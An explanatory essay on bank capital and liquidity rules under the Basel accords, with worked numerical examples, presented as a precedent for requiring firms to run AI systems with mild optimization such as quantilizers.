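# Bank capital requirements as a precedent for mandated safety margins in AI

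## What bank capital is and why banks are made to hold more of it

Bank capital requirements oblige a bank to raise a minimum share of its funding from its owners instead of from depositors and lenders. Most countries with international banks base them on a common standard, the Basel accords, first agreed in 1988. This capital absorbs losses when loans go bad, so a bank with more of it can survive a worse year. In an ordinary year, however, that bank earns its owners a lower rate of return than a bank that borrows more, so a cautious bank acting alone looks like a poor investment beside its competitors.

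In any competitive industry, a firm that gives up performance for safety loses ground to rivals that do not, and comes under pressure to follow them or shrink. Banking is unusual because governments have required all the large competitors to make this sacrifice for more than thirty years. There is now a record of what the safety margin cost, what it prevented and how banks found ways around it. That makes banking a useful precedent for a rule that would require firms in competitive industries to run their AI systems somewhat below the best performance available.

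Such a rule is based on mild optimization, which means designing an AI system to pursue its objective less than maximally, so that errors in the objective do less harm. For example, a parcel company's routing software might minimize the minutes per delivery, an objective that leaves out other things the company cares about, such as drivers' rest and quiet residential streets. Modest improvements on a human dispatcher's routes do little damage to these. As the software optimizes further, it increasingly saves time by sacrificing what the objective omits, for example by trimming breaks to the legal minimum and sending vans past a school at closing time. A milder setting might accept any route within 5% of the fastest and prefer, among those, routes that dispatchers have used before. One formal design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the better options among those a trusted reference would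 choose. The milder setting makes the company's deliveries slower, which puts it at a disadvantage to a competitor whose software optimizes fully.

### Assets, debts and the owners' share

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, such as loans, bonds, cash, and its deposits at the central bank. Its liabilities are what it owes, chiefly to depositors. Equity is assets minus liabilities, and it belongs to the shareholders. Regulators base their definition of capital on equity. The strictest class, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), consists mostly of common shares and retained earnings.

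Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits and other debt of 95, and equity of 5. The table shows this bank after a loss of 3% and after a loss of 6%, and then shows the 6% loss for a bank that started with equity of 10.

| | Assets | Deposits and debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After a 3% loss | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| After a 6% loss | 94 | 95 | −1 |
| After a 6% loss, starting with equity of 10 | 94 | 90 | 4 |

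When borrowers default on 3 of the loans, the bank writes its assets down to 97 and the shareholders bear the whole loss. They bear it at once, without any decision by managers or supervisors. Esho, Farag and Reynolds, who work in the secretariat of the Basel Committee, the body that drafts the accords, regard this feature as unique to common equity (*Bank regulation and supervision*, 2025). Other instruments that count towards capital absorb losses more slowly. Holders of subordinated debt, who are repaid after depositors, take a loss only after a liquidator has sold the bank's assets, and governments may not be willing to see a very large bank liquidated.

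A loss of 6% on its assets leaves the bank with 94 against debts of 95, which makes it insolvent. The shareholders lose everything, and the remaining loss of 1 falls on the depositors or on whoever insures them. Depositors who suspect this have a strong reason to withdraw immediately, because the first to withdraw are paid in full and the last may not be. A bank that started with equity of 10 would still have 4 left after the same loss. Capital protects against unexpected losses, while banks cover predictable losses on bad loans with provisions in their accounts.

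### Capital is not money in a vault

A bank's capital is a source of funds that is already in use. In the balance sheet above, the 5 of equity is already invested in the 100 of loans and securities. *Capital confusion*, an extract from Admati and Hellwig's book published by the Niskanen Center, compares this to buying a house with a $30,000 down payment. The buyer has $30,000 of equity, and all of that money is in the house. Cash in a vault is a reserve, which is an asset, and a separate kind of rule covers it. People commonly say that banks "hold" capital or "set it aside", and many conclude that a higher requirement takes money out of use. Regulators' own documents also say "hold capital", as shorthand for funding assets with that much equity. *Regulatory Capital Rule* (Admati, 2024), a comment letter to the American bank regulators, cites Senator Tim Scott's warning at a December 2023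 Senate hearing that the new rules would leave capital "on the sidelines" when it could be funding loans. *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2024) puts this confusion first in a list of 44 flawed claims about bank regulation.

Suppose regulators double the requirement for the bank in the table, from 5% of assets to 10%. The bank can respond in three ways, which Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2010) work through with different figures in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*. It can sell 50 of its assets and repay 50 of its debts, which leaves equity of 5 against assets of 50. It can issue 5 of new shares to repay debt and keep its loans as they were. Or it can raise about 5.6 of new equity and buy more assets. Only the first option shrinks the bank, so it can meet the higher requirement without lending less.

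Nobody familiar with bank accounting disputes this arithmetic. Admati's further claim, that more equity costs society little or nothing, is contested. The studies that Esho and colleagues review, for instance, weigh the benefits of higher requirements against the cost of more expensive loans.

### Why banks choose less capital than is good for everyone else

The main argument for regulation is that the people who decide how much a bank borrows do not bear all the consequences. The Niskanen Center extract compares a banker who calls equity expensive to a dye producer who objects to a ban on dumping waste in a river. The ban costs the producer $2 million and saves others $20 million. When a bank fails, its customers can lose access to savings, credit and payments, and even insured depositors suffer if their money arrives late. The harm can also start well before failure. The bank that lost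 3% of its assets has equity of 2 against assets of 97. To get back to a ratio of 5% without issuing new shares, it must sell 57 of those assets and repay debt with the proceeds, since equity of 2 supports only 40 in assets. If several banks do this at once, they push down the prices of the assets they are selling, which causes losses at other banks that own the same assets.

Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises around the world since 1970. They cite an estimate by Laeven and Valencia that the median crisis in a high-income country cost about 35% of a year's GDP in lost output over three years, and another, from a Basel Committee review, of 65%. Crises almost certainly reduce output, but these estimates of how much are rough. They differ widely, and because recessions also cause bank failures, some of the output would probably have been lost anyway.

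Governments have responded to this danger with safety nets, which weaken the one force that might have restrained banks without any rule. Lenders charge an ordinary company more interest when it borrows heavily, because its cushion against losses is thin. Insured depositors have no such reason to care, and large lenders to a very large bank may expect a rescue even where no law promises one. Danielsson (2026), in *Financial Regulations*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, argues that governments cannot credibly refuse a rescue, because once the losses are big enough, political pressure forces the authorities to act, as in the Overend & Gurney crisis of 1866 and the American panic of 1907. Banks can therefore keep borrowing cheaply, while taxpayers bear part of the risk.

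Some historical evidence supports this account. Admati and colleagues cite research by Berger, Herring and Szego, which found that equity made up more than half of the value of American banks in 1840 and that the long rise in borrowing since then has accompanied successive additions to the safety net. Most tax systems also favour debt by letting companies deduct interest, so guarantees are not the whole explanation. Admati adds that no healthy company outside banking chooses to borrow on anything like the scale that banks do. Defenders of the banks reply that deposits are a kind of money, which makes a bank's borrowing part of its product. This is a reasonable argument about deposits, but banks also borrow a great deal in other forms.

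Competition also pushes banks to hold less capital. Consider two banks that each have assets of 100, earn 4 on them in a normal year, and pay 3% on their debt. The bolder bank has equity of 5 and pays 2.85 in interest, so its owners earn 1.15, a return on equity of 23%. The cautious bank has equity of 10 and pays 2.7, so its owners earn 1.3, a return of 13%. In a bad year, when the assets lose 1, the bolder bank's owners lose 77% of their stake and the cautious bank's owners lose 37%. The higher return in good years compensates the bolder bank's owners for this extra risk, and Admati and colleagues are right that a lower return on equity does not in itself destroy value for shareholders. But they also note that managers whose pay depends on return on equity can lose from a safer balance sheet. The example also assumes that both banks borrow at 3%. Without guarantees, lenders would charge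 the bolder bank more, and its advantage would narrow.

A capital requirement removes the comparison among the banks it covers. How high to set it is harder to decide, because a banking system that never failed would also lend very little. Danielsson writes that societies want banks to take risks, and that risk brings occasional failure. Esho and colleagues, writing from inside the Basel Committee, likewise say that a regime without failures is not the objective.

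### Losses and withdrawals

Capital absorbs losses, while liquidity, which means having cash when it is needed, covers withdrawals. A bank can run short of one while it has plenty of the other. If depositors take 10 out of the bank in the table and it has 10 in cash, its assets fall to 90 and its debts to 85, so equity is still 5 and the shareholders lose nothing.

A bank that runs short of cash can lose equity even while every borrower is still paying. Suppose the bank has only 5 in cash, the rest of its assets are loans, and depositors ask for 20. It must raise 15 quickly, and a buyer who knows this might pay only 15 for loans with a face value of 18. The bank then has assets of 77 and debts of 75, so its equity has dropped from 5 to 2. Remaining depositors who hear of the drop have a reason to withdraw their money too. Banks could avoid the problem by matching each deposit with an asset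 of the same maturity, but a bank funded entirely by demand deposits could then make no term loans. Regulators chose a weaker requirement, the liquidity coverage ratio, which has been part of the rules since Basel III. It requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the expected net outflow over 30 days of stress.

In a real run, insolvency and illiquidity are hard to separate. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after a rush of withdrawals, had bought bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and its accounts did not show the full loss until it had to sell some of them. It then tried to raise new equity and could not. Admati concludes that the bank was already insolvent and that depositors were right to run; on this view, more equity would have prevented the failure. Others took the case as proof that a bank's survival depends on liquidity whatever its capital,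 which Admati and Hellwig list as a flawed claim. The withdrawals exposed losses that the bonds had already caused, so the case is poor evidence that capital does not matter.

### From Basel I to Basel III

Some countries regulated bank capital long before there was an international standard. Switzerland had minimum ratios in law from 1934. Even so, banks' capital fell relative to their assets in the decades after the Second World War. According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, a history of the rules in three countries, the average Swiss bank's ratio of capital to assets halved between 1940 and 1970, and the American ratio fell steadily from the 1960s, then sharply between 1971 and 1973.

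In 1974 two bank failures, Franklin National in the United States and Herstatt in West Germany, disturbed markets well beyond those countries. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee began serious work on capital in the early 1980s, when Latin American governments struggled with their debts to international banks. The Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Committee, describes what followed in its *History of the Basel Committee*.

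Central bank governors approved Basel I in July 1988. It required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets (assets multiplied by a percentage that reflects how risky they are) by the end of 1992. Part of its purpose was to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting the others. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. Basel II extended this in June 2004 to ordinary lending, with supervisors' approval. It was meant to make requirements track risk more closely.

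Three years later the financial crisis began, and the equity of some of the world's largest financial institutions stood at 2% or 3% of their total assets, about half that of the bank in the example above. Measured against risk-weighted assets, they had looked a good deal safer. The Committee published Basel III in December 2010. It demanded more capital, and more of it in the form of common equity, and added:

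- buffers above the minimum, which banks may run down in bad times if they accept limits on dividends and other payouts;
- a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights altogether and acts as a backstop;
- extra capital for banks whose failure would harm the whole system;
- the first international liquidity ratios.

A further package in 2017 completed the accord. Its best-known element is the output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its requirement by using its own models. The Niskanen Center extract is critical of the whole accord. Equity can still be as low as 3% of total assets, and Admati and Hellwig doubt that Basel III would have made much difference in 2007–2009 had it already applied.

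Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, these accords have no legal force and the Committee has no authority over states. Its members, the central banks and supervisors of 28 jurisdictions, decide by consensus and commit to writing the standards into their own rules on an agreed timetable. They may go further than the standards, and the Charter gives the Committee no power to punish members that fall short or run late. The agreed date for the 2017 package was January 2023, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Danielsson reports that, as of July 2026, the European Union had applied most of the package from January 2025 and postponed the market-risk part until 2027. The British version takes effect in January 2027. American regulators, whose earlier proposal was the subject of Admati's letter, started again with new proposals in March 2026.

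## How the required buffers are calculated and enforced

A risk-based capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The percentage at which each asset counts is its risk weight:

CET1 ratio = CET1 ÷ RWA, where RWA = (asset 1 × weight 1) + (asset 2 × weight 2) + …

Regulators set a minimum CET1 ratio. Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 billion and must keep a ratio of at least 8%.

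| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | RWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Corporate loans | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 650 |

The bank has risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 650, so it needs 52 of common equity Tier 1 (CET1), or 8%. If 100 of its corporate loans are repaid and it buys government bonds with the money, its RWA fall to 550 and the requirement falls to 44. The bank is as large as before but needs 8 less equity, because every 100 of corporate lending requires 8 of equity and lending to the government requires none.

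This example leaves out two kinds of risk. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, the part of its rulebook that sets out the calculation, also requires a bank to add RWA for market risk (losses from changes in the prices of securities it trades) and operational risk (losses from fraud, failed systems and similar events).

### The layers of the requirement

The 8% in the example is the Basel requirement for a bank in the lowest bracket of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, in a country with no countercyclical buffer. The bank also needs some lower-quality capital. Additional Tier 1 consists mostly of perpetual bonds that convert into shares or lose their value when the bank gets into trouble. Tier 2 consists mostly of long-term subordinated debt.

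| Layer | Share of RWA | Amount for the example bank |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 minimum | 4.5% | 29.25 |
| Capital conservation buffer (CET1) | 2.5% | 16.25 |
| G-SIB surcharge, lowest bracket (CET1) | 1.0% | 6.50 |
| **CET1 in all** | **8.0%** | **52.00** |
| Additional Tier 1 | 1.5% | 9.75 |
| Tier 2 | 2.0% | 13.00 |
| **Total capital** | **11.5%** | **74.75** |

The minimum for total capital, excluding buffers, is 8% of RWA, as in Basel I. This bank's CET1 requirement is also 8%, by coincidence.

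A bank may use CET1 in place of the lower-quality layers, but CET1 used this way cannot also count toward the buffer. A bank with a CET1 ratio of 8% and no other capital uses all of it to meet the 8% minimum for total capital, so it has no buffer. The example bank has the same CET1 ratio but a full buffer, because it also has Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 capital.

Every bank has the conservation buffer and may also have to hold a countercyclical buffer, which varies with the state of the economy. Under the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, each country names an authority that monitors credit growth and can add up to 2.5% of RWA when it judges that lending is growing dangerously fast. The authority gives banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately so that banks can use the released capital as soon as a downturn starts. A bank that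 lends in several countries applies a weighted average of their rates. If 60% of the example bank's private-sector lending were in a country with a 2% rate and the rest in a country with a zero rate, its own rate would be 1.2%, or another 7.8 of CET1.

The weighted average also addresses a competition problem. If a country's rate applied only to its own banks, foreign banks could take business from them by lending there with less capital. Committee members have therefore agreed to apply each other's rates, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' lending in those countries. In the United States, the rate starts at zero, and any increase lapses after 12 months unless the Federal Reserve renews or changes it.

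The G-SIB surcharge depends on a score for how much damage a bank's failure would do. It starts at 1% of RWA for banks that score 130 basis points or more, and increases with the score to 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5%. In the November 2025 list, which Danielsson reproduces, 15 of the 29 banks are in the 1% bracket and JPMorgan Chase is the only bank at 2.5%. The Basel Committee deliberately keeps the 3.5% bracket empty. If a bank ever reached it, the Committee would add a 4.5% bracket above it, so that even the largest bank would have a reason not to grow further.

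For the largest banks, American regulators replace the fixed conservation buffer with a stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve projects each bank's losses in a hypothetical severe recession. The buffer is the projected fall in the bank's CET1 ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. A bank with risky loans therefore gets a larger buffer than a bank with safe ones, even if the loans have the same standard risk weights. If the example bank's ratio fell by 2.8 points in the test and its planned dividends came to 0.4% of RWA, its buffer would be 3.2% and its full requirement 8.7% instead of 8%. *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), adds the countercyclical buffer and the surcharge on top, as the Basel rules do.

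Most large banks run well above all this. Danielsson puts the average CET1 ratio of large international banks near 14% in 2025.

### Standard risk weights

A bank that does not use its own models takes its weights from a table in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*. These are some of them, for countries that let banks rely on credit ratings:

| Asset | Risk weight |
|---|---|
| Bonds of a government rated AA− or better | 0% |
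| Bonds of a government rated BBB+ to BBB− | 50% |
| Loan to a company rated AA− or better | 20% |
| Loan to a company rated BBB+ to BBB− | 75% |
| Loan to an unrated small or medium-sized company | 85% |
| Loan to any other unrated company | 100% |
| Loan to a company rated below BB− | 150% |
| Credit card balances and personal loans | 75% |
| Mortgage of up to 50% of the home's value | 20% |
| Mortgage of 60% to 80% of the home's value | 30% |
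| Mortgage of 90% to 100% of the home's value | 50% |
| Most shareholdings | 250% |

In this table, the 50% weight from the example applies to borrowers who put down less than a tenth of the price. If the example bank's customers had typically borrowed 70% of the value of their homes, its mortgages would have a 30% weight, its RWA would be 590, and it would need 47.2 of CET1 instead of 52.

Regulators can thus lower the requirement without changing the 8% ratio. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* distinguishes between changing the required ratio and changing how banks calculate RWA. Cutting the example bank's mortgage weight from 50% to 30% reduces its required capital as much as cutting the required ratio from 8% to about 7.3%. The effect of a change in the weights is harder to see than a change in the headline ratio because it has to be worked out.

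The table is crude, and the Committee has added some safeguards. A bank must examine its borrowers itself at least once a year. If it concludes that a company is riskier than its rating implies, it must use a higher weight, but it may not use a lower weight for a company it considers safer. Guarantees count in full, as if they were loans, although they do not appear among a bank's assets. Undrawn credit lines count in part. The table is weakest on governments, because a country may let its banks use a lower weight for its own government's bonds in its own currency, whatever the rating. The 0% in the example can therefore apply to a government that investors consider risky.

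A bank's ratio can also fall without any loss. Suppose 100 of the corporate loans are to companies rated BB, and the rating agencies downgrade these companies to B in a recession. The weight on the loans rises from 100% to 150%, and the bank's RWA rise from 650 to 700. Its CET1 is still 52, but its ratio drops from 8% to 7.4%. The bank can restore the ratio by lending less, but the economy needs more lending at that point. Danielsson calls this procyclicality and sees it as one way that rules meant to create stability can destabilise. The Committee created the countercyclical buffer to address this problem, but he says putting it into practice is still a challenge.

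### Internal models and the output floor

With its supervisor's explicit approval, a bank may calculate RWA for some of its lending by putting its own estimates into the Committee's formula. The rulebook published by the Bank for International Settlements, or BIS, lists four inputs: the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, the share of the loan that the bank would then lose, the amount outstanding at default, and the loan's maturity. The formula converts them into the capital needed to absorb the losses of a year so bad that, under the model, it should occur only once in a thousand years.

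Small differences in the inputs can change the risk weight substantially. Suppose a corporate loan has two and a half years to run and the bank expects to lose 40% in a default. If the bank estimates the yearly probability of default at 1%, the formula gives a risk weight of about 82%. At 0.5%, it gives about 62%. Defaults among good borrowers are rare, so it takes many years of data to tell these two estimates apart, and the bank gains from choosing the lower one.

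The output floor limits how much a bank can gain by using its own models. A bank must use the RWA from its approved models or 72.5% of its RWA under the standard weights, whichever is higher. Suppose the example bank's models give an average weight of 20% for mortgages and 60% for corporate loans. Its modelled RWA are 360, but the floor is 72.5% of 650, or 471. At 8%, the bank needs 37.7 of CET1, compared with 28.8 under its own models and 52 under the standard weights. Once the floor binds, a more optimistic model does not reduce the requirement further.

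The floor applies to a bank's total RWA, not to its estimates for individual asset classes. In the Basel Committee's illustration, a bank's models give one class of assets RWA of 5, against 32 by the standard weights. The bank's total is 76 by its models and 140 by the standard weights, so the 72.5% floor raises the total to 101.5. The bank can still use its estimate of 5 in its own calculations, and a second bank with conservative models for its other assets could use the same estimate without the floor raising its total. The Committee's timetable phases in the floor, from 50% in 2023 to 65% in 2026 and 72.5% in January 2028.

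The Committee treats a country that permits only the standard weights, and not internal models, as fully compliant. In the United States, the largest banks currently have to calculate their ratios both ways. Federal Reserve staff proposed in March 2026 to drop the model-based calculation for credit risk and keep a single, more detailed standard calculation (Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*).

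### The leverage ratio

The output floor guards against bad models, but it offers no protection if the standard weights themselves are wrong. The leverage ratio does, because it ignores risk weights:

Leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure ≥ 3%

Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus Additional Tier 1. Under the BIS rulebook, total exposure includes essentially all the assets on the balance sheet, with separate rules for derivatives, securities lending and off-balance-sheet commitments. According to the Basel Committee's *Calculation*, the ratio is meant to restrain borrowing across the banking sector and to back up the risk-based rules with a simple measure. The BIS rulebook also requires G-SIBs to meet a leverage buffer of half their surcharge, so the example bank needs Tier 1 capital equal to 3.5% of its 1,000 in exposure, or 35.

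The bank's risk-based Tier 1 requirement is much higher, at 9.5% of RWA (the 6% minimum, the conservation buffer and the surcharge), or about 62. The leverage ratio therefore has no effect on this bank in normal times. If the bank sold all 500 of its corporate loans and bought government bonds, its RWA would fall to 150 and its risk-based requirement to about 14, but the leverage ratio would still require 35. The leverage ratio sets the higher requirement whenever the bank's RWA fall below about 368.

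The leverage ratio and risk weights make more sense together than either does alone. Danielsson points out that the leverage ratio treats a loan to the German government the same as a loan to a hot dog stand, so a bank bound only by this ratio does best by choosing the riskiest assets it can find. Risk weights discourage that, but on their own they let a bank borrow almost without limit against assets that regulators have wrongly called safe.

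One can also calculate the loss that would take a bank down to the 3% minimum. A loss L reduces capital and exposure by the same amount, so at the minimum (Tier 1 − L) ÷ (exposure − L) = 3%, which gives L = (Tier 1 − 3% of exposure) ÷ 0.97. If the example bank has just enough Tier 1 to meet its risk-based requirement, L is about 33, or 3.3% of its assets. Danielsson calculates this loss for real banks at the end of 2025. JPMorgan Chase had a leverage ratio of 5.8% and could have lost about $153 billion before reaching the minimum. ING, the largest Dutch bank, had a ratio of 4.5% and could have lost about $21 billion.

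### What happens when a bank falls into its buffer

A bank that drops below the 4.5% minimum faces intervention by its supervisor, and in a serious case the authorities may take it over and wind it down. A bank that is above the minimum but has used part of its buffer faces a milder, automatic penalty. It must keep a share of its earnings, and the share rises as the buffer shrinks. The Basel Committee divides the buffer into four equal bands. The table gives these bands for an ordinary bank, with a buffer of 2.5%, and for the example bank, whose surcharge raises its buffer to 3.5%.

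| CET1 ratio, ordinary bank | CET1 ratio, example bank | Earnings the bank must keep | Most it may pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 4.5% to 5.375% | 100% | 0% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 5.375% to 6.25% | 80% | 20% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 6.25% to 7.125% | 60% | 40% |
| 6.375% to 7% | 7.125% to 8% | 40% | 60% |
| Above 7% | Above 8% | 0% | No limit |

The limit covers dividends, share buybacks, discretionary bonuses and optional payments on Additional Tier 1 instruments. Suppose the example bank starts with exactly 52 of CET1 and writes off 10 of its corporate loans. Its CET1 falls to 42, its RWA to 640, and its ratio to 6.6%. If it earns 8 the following year, it may pay out at most 3.2, and keeping the other 4.8 lifts its ratio to 7.3%. If it earns the same in each of the next two years, it may pay out at most 4.8 a year and must keep 3.2. After three years it is back above 8% and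 free of the restriction, provided that its RWA have not grown. The bank can pay larger dividends sooner if it raises an equal amount of new capital from investors.

The bank can carry on lending and trading as usual while the penalty lasts. The penalty falls on shareholders and on the managers and staff who earn bonuses, the people the first section described as gaining from a thin cushion in good years. It starts automatically, which matters because a supervisor who had to make the decision in the middle of a crisis would be tempted to wait. Singling out a weak bank for punishment then might frighten its depositors.

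The Committee had two worries when it set the size of the penalty. If the limits were harsh, banks would treat the top of the buffer as the real minimum and never use it, so the first band is mild. But if the limits were too mild, a bank might stay inside the buffer permanently and undercut its rivals. Under the rules, banks should therefore not operate there in normal times "simply to compete with other banks and win market share", and supervisors may set a deadline for a bank to leave the buffer range. The Committee also rules out weakened banks making generous payouts to look strong, because other banks may feel they have to do the same. Experience suggests that banks not using their buffers was the more serious problem, since they were reluctant to do so in the Covid-19 recession even when authorities encouraged them to.

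American law works in the same way, with a maximum payout of 60%, 40%, 20% or nothing. A large bank has up to three buffers, based on the standard calculation, the model-based calculation and the leverage ratio, and the strictest applies. The restriction is not wholly automatic, because the Federal Reserve may permit a larger payout if the bank asks and the payment would not endanger the bank. G-SIBs that draw on their surcharge must also agree on a plan with their supervisor to rebuild it.

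### What supervisors add to the published numbers

All of these ratios depend on information that the bank itself produces, much of which it must publish. The templates in the BIS rulebook include a breakdown of lending by risk weight and, for banks that use internal models, a comparison of predicted and actual default rates. Outsiders can use these to compare banks, but they cannot check whether a particular loan has the right risk weight.

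The Basel Committee's risk weights come with conditions that only someone with access to a bank's files can verify. For example, the 85% weight applies to companies with annual sales of no more than €50 million. To use the mortgage weights, a bank must have a legally enforceable claim on a finished home, an independent and cautious valuation of it, and evidence that the borrower can afford the payments. A bank must also be able to show its supervisor that it has examined its borrowers properly. Supervisors can check these conditions, as can the inspectors they send to work inside the banks. An inspector might pull a sample of loans, look for borrowers who have stopped paying but whom the bank still lists as sound, and ask the developers of the bank's risk model why they left certain bad years out of their data.

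Supervisors can also raise the requirement for a single bank to cover risks that the standard calculation misses or understates. These additions fall under Pillar 2 of the Basel rules. If the example bank had lent most of its 500 in corporate loans to makers of car parts in one region, the formula would still give 52, the same as if the loans were spread across many industries and regions. A supervisor who noticed the concentration could ask for, say, another 1.5% of RWA, which is 9.75.

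Danielsson is sceptical about how well supervision works. Supervisors have fewer specialists than the banks they oversee and pay them less, and the banks know their own books far better. Supervisors take the blame when a bank fails but get no credit for crises that did not happen. Danielsson also argues that banks can demonstrate compliance more easily than safety, so both sides concentrate on the letter of the rules. These weaknesses make enforcement less effective, but a ratio that underpaid inspectors sometimes check is still much more useful than one that nobody could inspect.

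### The liquidity coverage ratio

Two further ratios deal with withdrawals. The main one, in the Basel Committee's *Liquidity Coverage Ratio*, is:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress ≥ 100%

The Committee specifies a stress scenario in which some household depositors leave, and companies and other banks withdraw much of what they have lent. In this scenario, a three-notch credit rating downgrade forces the bank to hand over more collateral, and customers draw on unused credit lines. For each kind of funding, the Committee sets a run-off rate, the share that the bank must assume will leave within 30 days.

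| Funding | Run-off rate |
|---|---|
| Insured household deposits of customers with close ties to the bank ("stable") | 5%, or 3% under the strongest insurance schemes |
| Other household deposits | 10% |
| Company deposits needed for payments and cash management | 25% |
| Other company deposits | 40%, or 20% if fully insured |
| Short-term money from other financial firms | 100% |
| Debt that matures after more than 30 days | 0% |

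According to the BIS rulebook, the rates for household deposits are minimums, and countries may set higher ones if their depositors are more nervous.

On the other side of the ratio, cash, central bank reserves and safe government bonds count at full value. Highly rated corporate bonds count at 85%, and some lower-rated bonds and shares at 50%. Assets counted at less than full value can make up no more than 40% of the total. The bank may subtract the payments it expects from borrowers from its outflows, but it must assume that it will lend back half of what households and ordinary companies repay. Expected receipts can offset at most 75% of outflows, so every bank needs some liquid assets, however well its receipts match its payments.

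Suppose the example bank funds its 1,000 of assets as in the table below and has also promised companies 100 in credit lines they have not yet used.

| Source | Amount | Assumed outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Stable household deposits | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Other household deposits | 150 | 15 (10%) |
| Uninsured company deposits | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Overnight borrowing from financial firms | 50 | 50 (100%) |
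| Bonds with more than a year to run | 225 | 0 |
| Capital | 75 | 0 |
| Undrawn credit lines to companies | (100) | 10 (10%) |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **135** |

If its borrowers are due to repay 30 during the month, the bank may count 15 of that, which leaves net outflows of 120. Its 200 of government bonds give it an LCR of 167%. Suppose the bank replaces 100 of its stable household deposits with overnight borrowing from financial firms and keeps the same assets. The assumed outflow on that 100 rises from 5 to 100, because household depositors seldom withdraw their money while overnight lenders can all withdraw theirs the next day. Net outflows rise to 215, and the LCR falls to 93%.

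Banks report the ratio to their supervisors at least monthly, and must notify them immediately if it falls below 100% or looks likely to. The Committee considers it entirely appropriate for a bank to go below 100% in a period of stress, since the liquid assets are meant to be used. There is no equivalent of the payout table, so supervisors decide on a response case by case. They look at why the ratio fell, how far and for how long, and whether the whole market is in trouble. They may ask only for an explanation and more frequent reports, or require the bank to reduce its risks. This lets supervisors use good judgement, but a bank cannot know in advance how they will respond if it uses its liquid assets.

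### The net stable funding ratio

The LCR covers one month, so a bank could meet it by repeatedly borrowing for 31 days to fund 25-year mortgages. The net stable funding ratio (NSFR) covers a year. It is the funding a bank can count on divided by the funding its assets require, and it must also be at least 100%.

Capital and debt with more than a year to run count in full as stable funding, stable household deposits at 95%, other household deposits at 90%, and short-term company deposits at 50%. Overnight money from financial firms does not count. With its original funding, the example bank has 865 of stable funding. Banks need stable funding equal to 85% of the value of long-term loans like those in the example, 5% of government bonds, and 5% of undrawn credit lines. If all the bank's loans have more than a year to run, it needs 695 of stable funding, so its NSFR is about 124%.

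### Where the cost arises

The liquidity rules cost a bank money because safe assets earn less than loans and stable funding usually costs more than short-term borrowing from the markets. Suppose corporate loans earn 5% after expected losses and expenses, and government bonds earn 3%. The example bank needs 120 of liquid assets to meet the LCR. If it would have kept 50 anyway to handle ordinary payments, the rule makes it hold an extra 70 in bonds instead of loans, which loses it 2% of that amount, or 1.4 a year. On CET1 of 52, this lowers its return by 2.7 percentage points before tax. The cost is lower if the two yields are closer, and a bank that would have kept 120 in bonds without the rule bears no cost. Bonds also need no risk-based capital, so a smaller capital requirement offsets part of the loss.

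After the bank swaps 100 of household deposits for overnight borrowing, its LCR is 93%, which leaves it 15 short of the liquid assets it needs. It can move 15 from loans to government bonds, which costs 0.3 a year at the same yields. Or it can replace 15 of the overnight borrowing by issuing bonds that run for several years. If investors want one percentage point more interest because they can no longer withdraw their money at a day's notice, this costs 0.15 a year, and the bank will choose it.

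## Why a buffer costs a bank money, and how much of that is a cost to society

Unlike the liquidity rules, a capital requirement lets a bank keep every loan it has, so any lasting cost must come from the price of its funding. Bankers argue that this price has to rise because shareholders, who bear losses first, expect a higher return than lenders, perhaps 10% a year rather than 3%.

The bank in the first section has assets of 100, debt of 95 and equity of 5. At those rates it needs 2.85 a year to pay its lenders and 0.50 to pay its shareholders, a total of 3.35. If it replaces 5 of its debt with new shares, it needs 2.70 and 1.00, a total of 3.70, and its borrowers would have to pay the extra 0.35. Baker and Wurgler (2014), in *Do Strict Capital Requirements Raise the Cost of Capital?*, quote a former JPMorgan managing director who reasons this way about an increase in equity from 5% to 30%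 of assets. He assumes that equity costs 5 percentage points more than debt, which implies that the bank's funding cost would rise by 1.25 percentage points.

### The Modigliani–Miller reply

In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that this calculation is wrong to keep the shareholders' return fixed at 10% when their risk has changed. If the bank's assets lose 1, that is 20% of a stake of 5 but only 10% of a stake of 10. Of the 10% return, 3 points are what shareholders could have earned by lending safely, and 7 points are payment for risk. With half the risk on each dollar, they should accept half the payment for risk, or 3.5 points, which brings their return to 6.5%. The bank then needs 0.65 for its shareholders and 2.70 for its lenders, which is still 3.35 in total.

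The total stays the same because the risk comes from the bank's loans, and the funding only determines who bears it. Admati and colleagues show that, by the bankers' reasoning, an A-rated company could borrow at 6%, buy the bonds of B-rated companies that return 7.5%, and report the 1.5-point difference as pure profit. Its shareholders would see that they had simply taken on more risk.

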